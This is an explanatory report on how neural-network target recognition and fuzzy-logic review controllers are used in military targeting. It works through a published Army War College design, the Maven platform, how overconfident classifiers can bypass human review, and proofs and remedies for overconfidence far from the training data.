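# Neural networks and fuzzy logic in military targeting: how readable they are, how they fail and how they are audited

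## What targeting software does and where the two kinds of component fit

Military targeting means choosing what to act against, ranking the choices and matching each one with a weapon or other means. Software that does parts of this work can contain two very different kinds of component. A supervised neural network is a layered numerical model whose parameters engineers fit to examples labelled with the right answer. In targeting, it is usually used to recognise objects in images and other sensor data. A fuzzy logic system applies if-then rules that can hold by degree. Designers have proposed fuzzy systems for judging how dangerous an approaching aircraft is, whether expected civilian harm is out of proportion to the military gain, and whether a person should check a result before it goes further. The network comes from data and the rules come mostly from experts, which affects how far a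 person can read each component, how it fails in unfamiliar conditions and what an auditor can check.

### The targeting cycle

American doctrine divides targeting by how early the staff know of a target. Deliberate targeting covers targets known early enough to include in a plan, and detailed planning for a day's air operations generally begins 72 hours ahead. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late for the plan, which the staff may have only minutes to handle. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out six steps for dynamic targets: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers abbreviate these steps as F2T2EA or call them the kill chain.

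In the find step, a sensor detects a possible target, such as a truck-mounted missile launcher on a road, and the staff nominate it for a closer look. In the fix step, they point more sensors at it until they have confirmed what it is and located it precisely enough to attack, and they estimate how long it will stay vulnerable. In the track step, they follow it continuously; if they lose it, they have to fix it again and perhaps find it again. In the target step, which is often the longest, they check the launcher against the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval. In the engage step, they confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to whoever operates the weapon. In the assess step, they collect information on what the strike did and, if necessary, recommend another.

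In practice the steps overlap. An armed drone may find and fix a target almost simultaneously, and staffs run steps in parallel to save time. Allies also divide the cycle slightly differently. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2022), describes a version with an extra "exploit" step before assessment. The outline of the cycle is public, but much of the working detail is not. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the manual shared by the US military services, has restricted distribution.

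### The software tasks inside it

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "tank" or "truck", mainly during the find, fix and track steps. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, describes a design in which neural networks continuously scan sensor feeds and alert an analyst to each new detection. However, a staff needs to know more than an object's class. The Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is, and what it intends to do. A label such as "T-72 tank" gives the type and may help establish allegiance, but it provides little information about intent.

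Threat evaluation ranks detected objects by the danger they pose to whatever the force is defending. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) reviews software that does this for ground-based air defence. Evaluators look at capability, such as an aircraft's weapons and its distance from the defended site, and at intent, which they infer from signs such as speed, heading, altitude and emissions from a fire-control radar. Capability is fairly easy to assess, but intent is often subjective. Roux and van Vuuren call threat evaluation a poorly defined process because it tries to reproduce an operator's thinking in real time. Written rules appeal to designers here partly because an experienced operator can say that a low, fast, direct approach is worrying, whereas it is hard to assemble thousands of radar tracks labelled with what each pilot meant to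 do.

Pairing targets with weapons is a better-defined problem and is mostly optimisation. A program can take the threats in order of priority and give each the best weapon still available, or it can search for the assignment that is best for all threats together. No known method completes the joint search quickly in every large case. Neither approach requires a neural network or a fuzzy rule.

US forces estimate civilian harm using a standard five-step method for collateral damage estimation. The Air Force publication lists the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool as mandatory for explosive and other kinetic weapons. Proportionality is a separate legal judgement about whether the expected harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders make that judgement with advice from military lawyers. Fuzzy designs for proportionality are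 attempts to write part of it down as graded rules.

The remaining task is to decide which cases a person must look at, and one system can use both kinds of component to do this. Lowrance and colleagues say that a satellite sweep could yield thousands of possible targets in seconds, far more than the available analysts could inspect one by one. They propose a fuzzy logic controller, which turns measured inputs into degrees of membership, applies its rules and combines the results into one output. Its inputs are the recognition network's confidence and a setting for how much risk the commander will accept. The output is a minimum, moderate or maximum level of human involvement in the steps before the strike. At all three levels, a person must still give the final authorisation.

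### How each component works

Suppose a fruit packer wants a camera to sort apples, pears and quinces. Engineers collect several thousand photographs and label each with the correct name. The network takes in the brightness of the pixels as numbers and passes them through its layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. This lets later layers respond to combinations of pixels, such as an outline or a patch of rough skin. The last layer produces one raw score per fruit. These scores are useless at first. A training procedure compares them with the label, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and goes through the whole collection many times.

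A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Raw scores of 2.0 for apple, 1.0 for pear and 0.1 for quince become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The 0.66 is the softmax confidence in "apple". Lowrance and colleagues interpret such a number as the probability that the class is present in the image. The formula doesn't guarantee this, and the interpretation is safe only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, about 66 in every 100 photographs that score 0.66 should show the fruit named.

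A fuzzy system can run the fan in the packer's greenhouse. An ordinary thermostat with a threshold of 25 degrees keeps the fan off at 24.9 and turns it on at 25. A fuzzy controller instead uses fuzzy sets, which are categories that a value can belong to partly. Each set has a membership function, a curve that gives the degree of membership from 0 to 1. The grower might have "warm" fall steadily from 1 at 22 degrees to 0 at 27, while "hot" rises from 0 to 1 over the same range. Air at 24 degrees is then warm to degree 0.6 and hot to degree 0.4. The 0.4 measures how well "hot" describes a temperature the grower knows exactly, not the probability that the air is hot.

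The list of if-then rules is called the rule base. The fan controller needs two rules: if the air is warm, run the fan at half speed; if it is hot, run it at full speed. At 24 degrees both rules apply, each weighted by how well it fits the temperature, and the controller combines them into 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70 per cent of full speed. At 24.1 degrees the fan runs at 71 per cent, so its speed changes gradually, with no sudden switch. Rules with several inputs join them with "and"; the review controller of Lowrance and colleagues has two inputs and nine such rules.

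Engineers can also merge the two techniques in a neuro-fuzzy system. It keeps the form of a fuzzy system, but its designers use neural network training methods to fit the membership functions or rule outputs to data. The resulting rules may differ from any an expert would write.

### Readable models, brittle models and changed conditions

Interpretability is how far a person can understand from the model itself why it gives its outputs. The grower can use the controller's two curves, two rules and one sum to explain why the fan is running at 70 per cent. Anyone with the fruit network's file can read every weight, but nobody can tell from a list of millions of weights why the network classified a particular quince as a pear.

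Engineers therefore often use a second method to explain the network's output afterwards. This is called a post-hoc explanation, and one common form is a heat map that colours the pixels estimated to have most influenced the score. The map can look convincing and still be wrong. Interpretable rules can also be wrong. The fan rules would be just as clear if the grower had set "hot" ten degrees too high. When a fuzzy controller takes a network's confidence as an input, a reader can follow how the controller uses that number but not how the network produced it.

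All classifiers make mistakes, and some are tolerable. Lowrance and colleagues give the example of a network that labels a T-72 tank as a T-90, a later Russian model. If this happens in about 5 of every 100 images, both in testing and in the field, it is ordinary error and a commander can allow for it. A brittle system performs well within some bounds and much worse outside them. An invented example is a network that is right on 95 of 100 summer images but only 50 of 100 images with snow. A test that used only summer images would not reveal the problem. Fuzzy controllers can also be brittle, even though their output changes smoothly as an input moves from, say, 24 to 25 degrees. In a situation that whoever wrote the rules never considered, the controller may still return a plausible number.

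Such drops often come from distribution shift, which occurs when people use a component in conditions that differ from those engineers developed it in. Three forms matter for targeting, because each needs a different remedy.

Vehicles of a known class can look different from the training images even though their correct labels stay the same. Lowrance and colleagues describe a classifier trained only on images of exposed targets in summer, which then has to identify partly concealed ones in winter. Their remedy is to keep collecting new examples and retrain periodically. Airwars, a group that campaigns on civilian harm, lists unfamiliar settings and lighting among the weaknesses of the image networks used in target recognition. Its explainer, *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, is built around a fictional strike and offers this as a general caution, without a measurement.

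A network whose only labels are "tank", "truck" and "launcher" has no correct label for a combine harvester. Softmax gives the three labels scores that add up to 1, so unless the designers have added a way to reject an object, the network will classify the harvester as one of the three, possibly with high confidence. More training photographs of tanks, such as winter scenes, would not fix this. The network needs another label or a separate test for unfamiliar objects.

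The right answer for a given input can change over time. A fuzzy rule that rates any low, fast aircraft on course for a defended base as a high threat may be sound for months, until relief flights begin to use the same approach. Their speed, height and heading match the rule, but a high threat rating is now wrong. No check on the sensor data will reveal the problem, because the data are not unusual. Someone has to know about the relief flights and change the rule or, for a trained network, the labels.

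### What is publicly documented

Maven Smart System is the main public example of learned recognition in the field. The fullest account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. "Maven" is the name of the whole programme, which includes the target recognition models. Maven Smart System is the platform that shows users the output of those models alongside other intelligence. At US Central Command, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. According to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), the data company Palantir developed the platform and the government owns it.

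Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box, and human analysts are responsible for validating the labels. A user can select a detection, compare strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. One program covers recognition, pairing and part of the human review. An algorithm proposes and ranks the strike assets. CSIS describes some of the constraints on the choice but not how the ranking is calculated, so it is unclear from its account whether the algorithm uses any graded rules.

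Use of the platform has grown fast. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. At the same conference, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war against Iran. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October, and Poland has since bought it, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). These figures measure uptake and the pace of strikes, not how many of the yellow boxes had the right label.

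No publicly known fuzzy system matches this scale. Most of those described openly are research designs, and the review controller from the Army War College is a proposal whose authors leave experiments to future work. The public record is weak evidence of what armed forces use, however. Roux and van Vuuren noted that developers typically keep the inner workings of threat evaluation and weapon assignment systems secret, so fuzzy rules may be in service without any outsider knowing.

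Some of the same platforms now also include large language models, which are neural networks trained on a very broad range of text and other material. In Maven, they let users ask questions about documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude did this work at first. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported the plan to replace it. Palantir's technology chief has since named the successors as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Language models in Maven also helped to identify potential targets, which overlaps with the work of recognition networks, according to BBC sources cited by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można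 po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. This report nevertheless focuses on recognition networks and rule systems, which raise their own questions regardless of which language model is used with them.

There are several kinds of evidence about these two components. A published design explains what each part is meant to do and lets a reader trace the calculation, but it cannot show that the system works in the field. A mathematical proof can establish what a certain form of model must do with any input, as long as the real component has that form. Benchmark experiments measure how often a network or a fuzzy evaluator is right, and how much its accuracy falls under changes that the experimenters chose. Tests of explanations can establish whether a heat map or a list of rules matches what the model computes, and whether it helps people make better decisions. Reports from operations are the only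 evidence of real use, but they are limited by secrecy and come from witnesses with a stake in the matter, as in the dispute over Maven's part in the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. In an audit, someone entitled to find fault examines a system, its data and its records against stated requirements. An audit can establish whether that particular system meets those requirements, as far as the auditor has access.

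## A published design that joins a neural network to a fuzzy controller

The designers of the review controller from the US Army War College published enough of its arithmetic for a reader to redo it. Lowrance and colleagues presented the controller at a conference in Orlando, and SPIE, a society for optical engineers, published the paper on 6 June 2022. *Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023) describes the same controller and adds advice on checking the network that feeds it.

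The designers were planning for a war against a comparable enemy, with thousands of targets a day. In the counterinsurgency campaigns of the previous two decades, staffs mostly targeted individuals or small groups and could spend weeks or months on one target. Lowrance and colleagues argue that having an analyst recheck every detection in a large war would sometimes be too cautious. They compare their alternative to driver-assistance software, where the driver supervises and takes over when the software's confidence drops.

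### The three levels of review

At the maximum level, people lead every step. Software can help, but a person must verify each output before the target goes to the next step. At the minimum level, software does everything up to the last step. It detects and classifies the object, selects a weapon or unit to strike it, and estimates the danger to civilians and friendly troops. An officer in the fires cell, the team that runs artillery and other strikes, then reviews the result and decides whether to order the strike.

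The moderate level adds two conditions to the minimum level. In the example in *Trusting AI*, the network's confidence must exceed 95 per cent and the estimated likelihood of unintended consequences must be below 5 per cent. If an output fails either condition, a person inspects it.

The controller's two inputs, the network's confidence and the commander's risk tolerance, each run from 0 to 100. The commander sets the tolerance with something like a dimmer knob, and might turn it down in a dense city with many civilians and up in open terrain or when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. Lowrance and colleagues considered letting commanders adjust the confidence threshold directly, but thought few would find it intuitive to translate a mission's risk into a classifier score.

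They expect the knob to stay in one position for some time, while the network's confidence changes with every detection. Within a single mission, then, that confidence alone determines which targets get more review than others, so errors in it matter a great deal.

### The worked example

The paper's example uses a confidence of 66 and a risk tolerance of 33. The controller sorts each input into three fuzzy sets: low, moderate and high. Neighbouring sets overlap, and both values fall at the middle of an overlap. The confidence therefore belongs to the moderate and high sets to degree 0.5 each, and the risk tolerance belongs to the low and moderate sets to degree 0.5 each.

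Each of the nine rules covers one combination of categories. The paper's text gives the outputs of three rules, and the other six appear only in a shaded diagram. In the table below, the six entries with an asterisk are assumptions. They follow the pattern of the three stated rules, in which review decreases as confidence or tolerance rises.

| Network confidence | Low risk tolerance | Moderate risk tolerance | High risk tolerance |
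|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Maximum | Maximum* | Moderate* |
| Moderate | Maximum* | Moderate | Minimum* |
| High | Moderate* | Minimum* | Minimum |

Each input belongs to two sets, so four rules apply at once. The controller multiplies the two degrees of membership to get each rule's strength, which here is always 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It then turns the three levels of review into numbers (0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum) and averages the four outputs, weighted by strength.

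| Rule that applies | Strength | Output | Strength × output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate confidence and moderate tolerance | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| High confidence and moderate tolerance | 0.25 | 0* | 0 |
| Moderate confidence and low tolerance | 0.25 | 1* | 0.25 |
| High confidence and low tolerance | 0.25 | 0.5* | 0.125 |

The strengths add up to 1, so the weighted average is the sum of the last column, 0.5. The controller picks the minimum level if the average is below 0.25, the maximum if it is above 0.75, and the moderate level otherwise, so this detection gets moderate review. Since 66 is also well below the example threshold of 95, an analyst would have to inspect it.

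The assumed entries do not affect this result, as long as higher confidence or tolerance never leads to more review. Under that condition, the most permissive table consistent with the three stated rules gives an average of exactly 0.25 and the strictest gives exactly 0.75, both within the moderate band.

### What an auditor can read and what stays opaque

An auditor with the controller's settings could check all of this without knowing any machine learning. The settings are nine rules, the membership curves for two inputs, three output values and two cut-offs. If both inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are 10,201 combinations, and a short script could list the level of review for every one. The auditor could then look for cases where higher confidence leads to more review, or where the result is plainly too lenient. In the table above, for example, low confidence with high tolerance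 leads to moderate review. A military lawyer might reasonably ask whether a detection that the network scores so low should ever get less than the maximum review.

The auditor would also need a few details that the paper leaves open. Lowrance and colleagues allow the designer to take the smaller of the two degrees of membership instead of multiplying them, and to combine the rules by some method other than the weighted average. In the worked example, the smaller degree is 0.5 for every rule, so all four rules still have equal weight and the average is unchanged. With other inputs, taking the smaller degree can give a different result from multiplying.

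This kind of examination would reveal a weakness in the argument for fuzzy logic here. *Trusting AI* presents the technique as a way to avoid hard dividing lines, such as a scale on which 32 counts as low and 34 as moderate. The average changes smoothly, but the cut-offs then convert it into one of three levels, which brings the hard lines back. For example, if a detection has a confidence of 90, which counts as wholly high, and the knob is at 33, the assumed table gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, just enough for moderate review. At 34, the average falls below 0.25 and the controller switches to the minimum. The line depends on both inputs, which is better than a single threshold for confidence, but a commander could still cross it by turning the knob slightly.

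Averaging can also hide a disagreement between rules. In the worked example, one rule gives maximum review and another gives minimum, but the commander sees only "moderate". An auditor can at least find the disagreement by looking at the four rules.

The rule base stays this easy to read only while it is small. The designers suggest adding two inputs: the software's choice of weapon and the likelihood of collateral damage or harm to friendly troops. With three categories for each of four inputs, a complete rule base would have 81 rules. A person could still read them all but would find it much harder to notice a bad one.

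None of this explains to the auditor why the network's confidence was 66. The score may have come from the outline of a turret, or from a patch of disturbed soil that happened to appear near tanks in the training images. When the controller classifies 66 as half moderate and half high, it only places the number on a scale that the designers drew, and adds no information about the object in the image. *Trusting AI* recommends networks that highlight the parts of an image that most affected the classification, a form of post-hoc explanation.

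### When the confidence is false

Suppose the network labels 100 objects as missile launchers, each with a confidence of 90, but only 25 are launchers. The other 75 are trucks loaded with long pipes, which never appeared in the training images. These numbers are invented, though an Air Force official has described a test with similar ones. There are also mathematical reasons why a network can give high scores to unfamiliar objects.

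The commander is fighting in open terrain and has set the knob to 90. Both inputs are now fully high, so only one rule applies. It is one of the three rules the paper states, and it assigns minimum review when confidence and tolerance are both high. Its strength is 1 × 1 = 1, the average is 0, and all 100 detections go straight to the officer who gives final authorisation. If 90 meant 90% correct, as it appears to, about 10 of the detections would be wrong, but 75 are.

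If the network had reported its true success rate of 25, an analyst would have inspected every detection. A confidence of 25 is more low than moderate, and with high tolerance the assumed table gives an average of at least 0.25. That means moderate review, in which an analyst inspects every detection because 25 is below the threshold of 95. The controller applied its rules correctly in both cases, but the false number meant that no analyst inspected the detections that needed it.

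If a more cautious commander sets the knob to 33, the same false 90 leads to moderate review, as calculated above, and an analyst inspects the detections because 90 is below 95. If the network had reported 97, the detections would have skipped that inspection. Commanders set the knob to suit the mission, not to protect against a faulty network. A commander in open terrain with few civilians around has no reason to turn it down unless someone has already noticed that the confidence scores are wrong.

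In *Trusting AI*, the designers argue that the controller makes commanders accountable for the accuracy of their own risk assessments. But in the invented case, the commander judged the mission correctly and was misled about the network. Responsibility would also have to extend to whoever approved the network for use and whoever was supposed to be monitoring it.

### The designers' replies

The designers expect networks to make mistakes and propose several safeguards. Some would guard against false confidence, but only if staff apply them to detections with high scores.

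As a first safeguard, Lowrance and colleagues want analysts to spot-check some of the sensor data without cues from the software. This is mainly to find targets that the network missed, since a missed target never reaches the controller and no rule can send it for review. An analyst who happened to look at an image of a pipe truck would probably recognise it, but someone would discover the network's mistake only by comparing the analyst's reading with the network's label. The paper doesn't describe that comparison.

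*Trusting AI* offers a much more suitable check. If the network is well calibrated, analysts should overturn about 20 per cent of the calls it makes at 80 per cent confidence, and a markedly different rate is a reason to investigate. By the same logic, they should overturn about 10 per cent of calls at 90 per cent confidence, but in the invented case they would overturn about 75 per cent. A random sample of 20 detections would be enough to show this, because an analyst would expect to find 2 errors and would find about 15.

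Under minimum review, no analyst looks at these high-confidence detections, so the staff cannot calculate how often analysts would overturn the network's label. The final officer's rejections are a poor substitute, because officers can reject a strike for many reasons unrelated to the label. To measure the rate, the staff would have to send a random share of high-confidence detections to analysts regardless of what the controller decides. It would also help if those analysts could not see the network's label. Otherwise, a low rate might mean either that the network is good or that the analysts are simply agreeing with it. This check takes little time, and the published design would be considerably safer if it were a fixed part of the controller.

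The designers propose adding false detections to the training data as negative examples. This retraining comes too late to prevent the first errors, and it depends on someone finding them. The designers also suggest storing detections with moderate confidence for review, because the network is uncertain about them. This is a sensible use of limited labelling time, but it would miss a pipe truck with a score of 90. The network could be retrained several times on its uncertain cases and keep making the same confident mistake.

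Two of the safeguards in *Trusting AI* don't require anyone to examine individual detections. One is a model card, a short document for users that describes what data a network learned from, how well it performed and where they should not use it. The sample card in the monograph is for a network that recognises tracked military vehicles. Its developers used 15,000 labelled images collected from commercial sources between 2000 and 2019, and held some back for testing. The card describes the network's confidence as calibrated. But this result applies to images like those in the collection, which lacks one new class of tank, and the developers did not break down performance by lighting or image resolution.

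The sample card also contains two rules that would have mattered in the invented case. The first is that the network does not classify an object if its confidence is below 45 per cent, so an accurate score of 25 would have produced no label. The second requires a human operator to confirm or deny every identification. This is incompatible with the controller's minimum level, where nobody reviews the identification until the final step. An auditor comparing the two documents would have to ask which one the unit was following.

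The other safeguard is to monitor for data drift, the monograph's term for distribution shift. If snow covered the whole battlefield, the overall statistics of the images would change and the staff might notice before anyone found a wrong label. A few dozen pipe trucks in otherwise familiar terrain would barely affect those statistics. The published controller also has no input for a drift warning, since it takes only confidence and risk tolerance. The designers say that others can add inputs. A third input that measures how familiar an image is could force maximum review when the image looks unlike the training data, although that measure would need its own tests.

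### The final human decision

The design's main safeguard is the officer who authorises the strike, whose review Lowrance and colleagues describe as a failsafe. An officer who opened the image and studied it could well see a truck full of pipes. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) makes a similar point about classifiers in general, noting that if one identifies a tank, operators can check the result against the sensor data. He adds that assessing trust in such systems is straightforward in concept but difficult in practice.

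The protection this gives depends on how many errors reach the officer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the officer catches four of every five wrong labels. If the network's 90 were accurate, 10 of the 100 detections would be wrong and 2 would get through. With 75 wrong, 15 would get through. If an analyst with the same success rate had checked the detections first, and the two made their mistakes independently, only 3 of the 75 would get through. So the officer reduces the harm a great deal but cannot make up for the missing analyst. The comparison is also generous to the officer, who is assumed to catch the same share of errors as the analyst despite having to make the legal checks in the same review.

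The officer may also be under time pressure. Lowrance and colleagues recommend giving several officers the authority to approve strikes and letting busy fires cells pass targets to others, so that the last step does not become a new bottleneck. Spreading the work should give each officer more time per target. But the paper does not specify how long a review should take, or whether the officer must look at the original image as well as the software's summary.

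People also tend to accept software's output, which psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting AI* claims that the controller addresses this bias by showing people when the machine is uncertain. This works when a bad detection gets a low confidence score. But if a bad detection gets a score of 90, the officer sees high confidence and a case that the controller has assigned to minimum review, and both suggest that there is little to worry about.

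Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a hypothetical target identification task. The cadets made a first identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They showed less automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. This is encouraging for the Army War College design, since its final officers would have had similar training. But the cadets were volunteers answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, conditions very different from those in a fires cell with a queue of targets. Officers who are less biased than the public could also still approve many wrong detections.

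Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made significantly more errors of automation bias when the software was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen the network identify launchers correctly for months would therefore be poorly prepared when the pipe trucks arrive. In his later monograph, Pfaff argues that trust based on past reliability is not enough on its own and can worsen the shortcomings of human judgement.

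Lowrance and colleagues report no experiment, so it is unclear whether the whole arrangement would catch enough errors. They leave for future work how well the controller speeds up targeting responsibly and whether an adjustable risk setting leads people to trust the system more. The failure described here would be fairly simple to test. Researchers could give the controller a mix of correct detections and wrong ones with deliberately inflated confidence, then count how many wrong labels the officers approve at each level of review.

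The designers also suggest that reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, could replace the fuzzy rules. The controller would receive a penalty when a person had to correct the result of one of its decisions. This would remove the nine readable rules and could make false confidence harder to detect. People can correct only the detections they check, so a controller that sent fewer detections to analysts would receive fewer penalties for the mistakes they would have found.

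## What mathematics shows about readability and unfamiliar inputs

In the invented case of the pipe trucks, a recognition network gave a confidence of 90 to objects that appeared nowhere in its training images, and the fuzzy controller had no way to detect the error. Mathematics can explain why a network may do this. It also shows that a fuzzy system can guarantee less about its behavior on unusual inputs than it first appears. The proofs do not estimate how often the bad cases occur.

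### Why an unknown object still gets a known label

As in the fruit example, softmax turns a network's raw scores into confidences. If the labels are tank, truck and launcher, and exp(s) stands for *e* raised to the power s, the confidence in "truck" is

exp(truck score) ÷ [exp(tank score) + exp(truck score) + exp(launcher score)]

For a clear photograph of a truck, the raw scores might be 2 for tank, 5 for truck and 1 for launcher. Their exponentials are 7.39, 148.41 and 2.72, which add up to 158.52. Dividing each by the total gives confidences of 0.047, 0.936 and 0.017.

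The formula divides each exponential by the sum of all three, so the confidences add up to 1 and no share is left for "none of these". The combine harvester in the earlier example therefore gets one of the three labels.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores, which might have helped to flag an unfamiliar input. Suppose the harvester fits every label badly and gets raw scores of −8, −5 and −9. The gaps between these scores are the same as for the real truck, and softmax depends only on the gaps, so the network also labels the harvester a truck with confidence 0.936. An engineer could look at the raw scores instead, but their level is an unreliable warning because training compares only the softmax output with the correct label, so nothing forces a low score to mean "unfamiliar".

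### Confidence far from the training data

Many image networks use a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every raw score is a linear function of the input, calculated by multiplying each input number by a fixed weight, then adding the results and a constant.

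Multiplying all the numbers in an input by a growing factor moves the input outwards in a straight line. It can pass through each region only once, and there are finitely many, so it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, every raw score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the score with the highest rate and the others keeps growing. If the rates are 0.5 for truck, 0.3 for tank and 0.1 for launcher, and the constants are zero, the confidence in "truck" is 0.40 at a factor of 1, 0.87 at a factor of 10 and 0.99995 at a factor of 50.

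Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that when an input is multiplied by a growing factor, the network's confidence in one label approaches 1 in almost every direction. The theorem requires a network whose scores are linear within each region of the input space, which includes networks with the usual convolutional and pooling layers. It also requires that no two labels have the same weights in the outermost region the input reaches, a condition that an ordinarily trained network would hardly ever break. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit.

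Ordinary images do not meet that last condition, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested how much it matters. They took images of random noise, multiplied each by the smallest factor that produced 99.9 per cent confidence, and then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. For four networks trained on standard image collections, between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95 per cent. The networks were therefore still overconfident on images that the theorem doesn't cover.

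Some targeting inputs have no natural upper limit, so a faulty sensor can report almost any speed or signal strength unless engineers impose one. One bad number may be enough for the result to apply, since *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends it to cases where only some of the inputs grow and the rest stay normal.

Replacing ReLU with a smoother function may not stop a network's error from growing outside the range of its data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured a network that used GELU, a popular smooth alternative. Its error grew without levelling off on both sides of the data, even though GELU becomes flat for large negative inputs. They measured only one kind of network, and they caution that the ReLU proofs do not automatically carry over.

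By contrast, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on eight datasets of images and text in which predictions often drifted towards one constant answer as the inputs became less like the training data. This answer was the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that is the share of each class in the training labels. In the networks examined internally, unfamiliar images produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants dominated the result.

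The two findings are compatible because Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit, whereas the experiments mostly used images with added noise, rotation or a different visual style. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead a network and which an enemy has an obvious motive to make. The constant answer is cautious only if the training labels were balanced. If 80 per cent of the training images showed trucks, a network that reverts to the best guess it can make without seeing the image would label the harvester a truck with a confidence of 0.80.

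### Remedies for false confidence

Two simple remedies do not fix the problem the theorem describes. Engineers often improve calibration by dividing all raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. This shrinks the gaps between scores, but a gap that grows without limit still does so after division by 2 or 10. Rejecting low-confidence detections also fails, because the detections the theorem describes have high confidence.

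Hein and colleagues propose a change to training, called ACET, that adds noise images to the training data. ACET searches near each noise image for the version that makes the network most confident, then trains the network to give every label the same confidence on that version. They tested it on a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, such as cars and birds. Average top confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes, without reducing accuracy on the original task. But average top confidence stayed at 0.764 on photographs from a related collection with other classes, which are much more like the harvester than random noise is.

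ACET provides no guarantee, and the theorem still applies to the retrained network. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained a guarantee by adding a second kind of model. It estimates how typical an image is of the training data and how typical it is of a large, mixed collection of other images. The combined system then takes a weighted average of the network's confidence and an equal split between the labels, with more weight on the equal split when the image is more typical of the other collection.

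Suppose the harvester looks nine times more typical of the mixed collection than of the training data, and the system starts by treating the two sources as equally likely. Its confidence in "truck" becomes 0.1 × 0.936 + 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.39. The label stays the same because the averaging preserves the order of the labels, but a confidence of 39% would send the detection to an analyst, while 94% might not. Far enough from the training data, the confidence provably approaches an equal split among the labels.

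Another remedy, the Bayesian approach, is to keep a spread of plausible weights instead of one fixed set and average their predictions. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that doing this in the last layer alone keeps confidence below 1 however far an input is from the training data. The system divides the score by a measure of uncertainty. Both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio settles at a constant. The proof covers only two classes, but their experiments suggest that the method also helps with more classes.

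The constant may still be uncomfortably high, since a ratio that settles at 3 corresponds to a confidence of 0.95. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) added a term that makes uncertainty grow faster than the score in a follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. The ratio then shrinks towards zero, and confidence approaches an equal split between the classes, however many there are. Engineers can add the term to an already trained Bayesian network.

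Some networks also contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard average and spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such step keeps the expected output bounded for any input. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks trained until they stop improving, and its experiments showed the same pattern in small real networks. But bounded scores can still produce high confidence. If the truck score is 10 and the other two are 0, softmax gives a confidence of 0.9999.

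Kang and colleagues use the drift they observed. They train a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, which is 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With three equally common classes, the average reward for a blind guess is −2.33, so a network that falls back on predicting these average rewards will abstain. This is a sensible design for a system with human reviewers, as long as the drift occurs.

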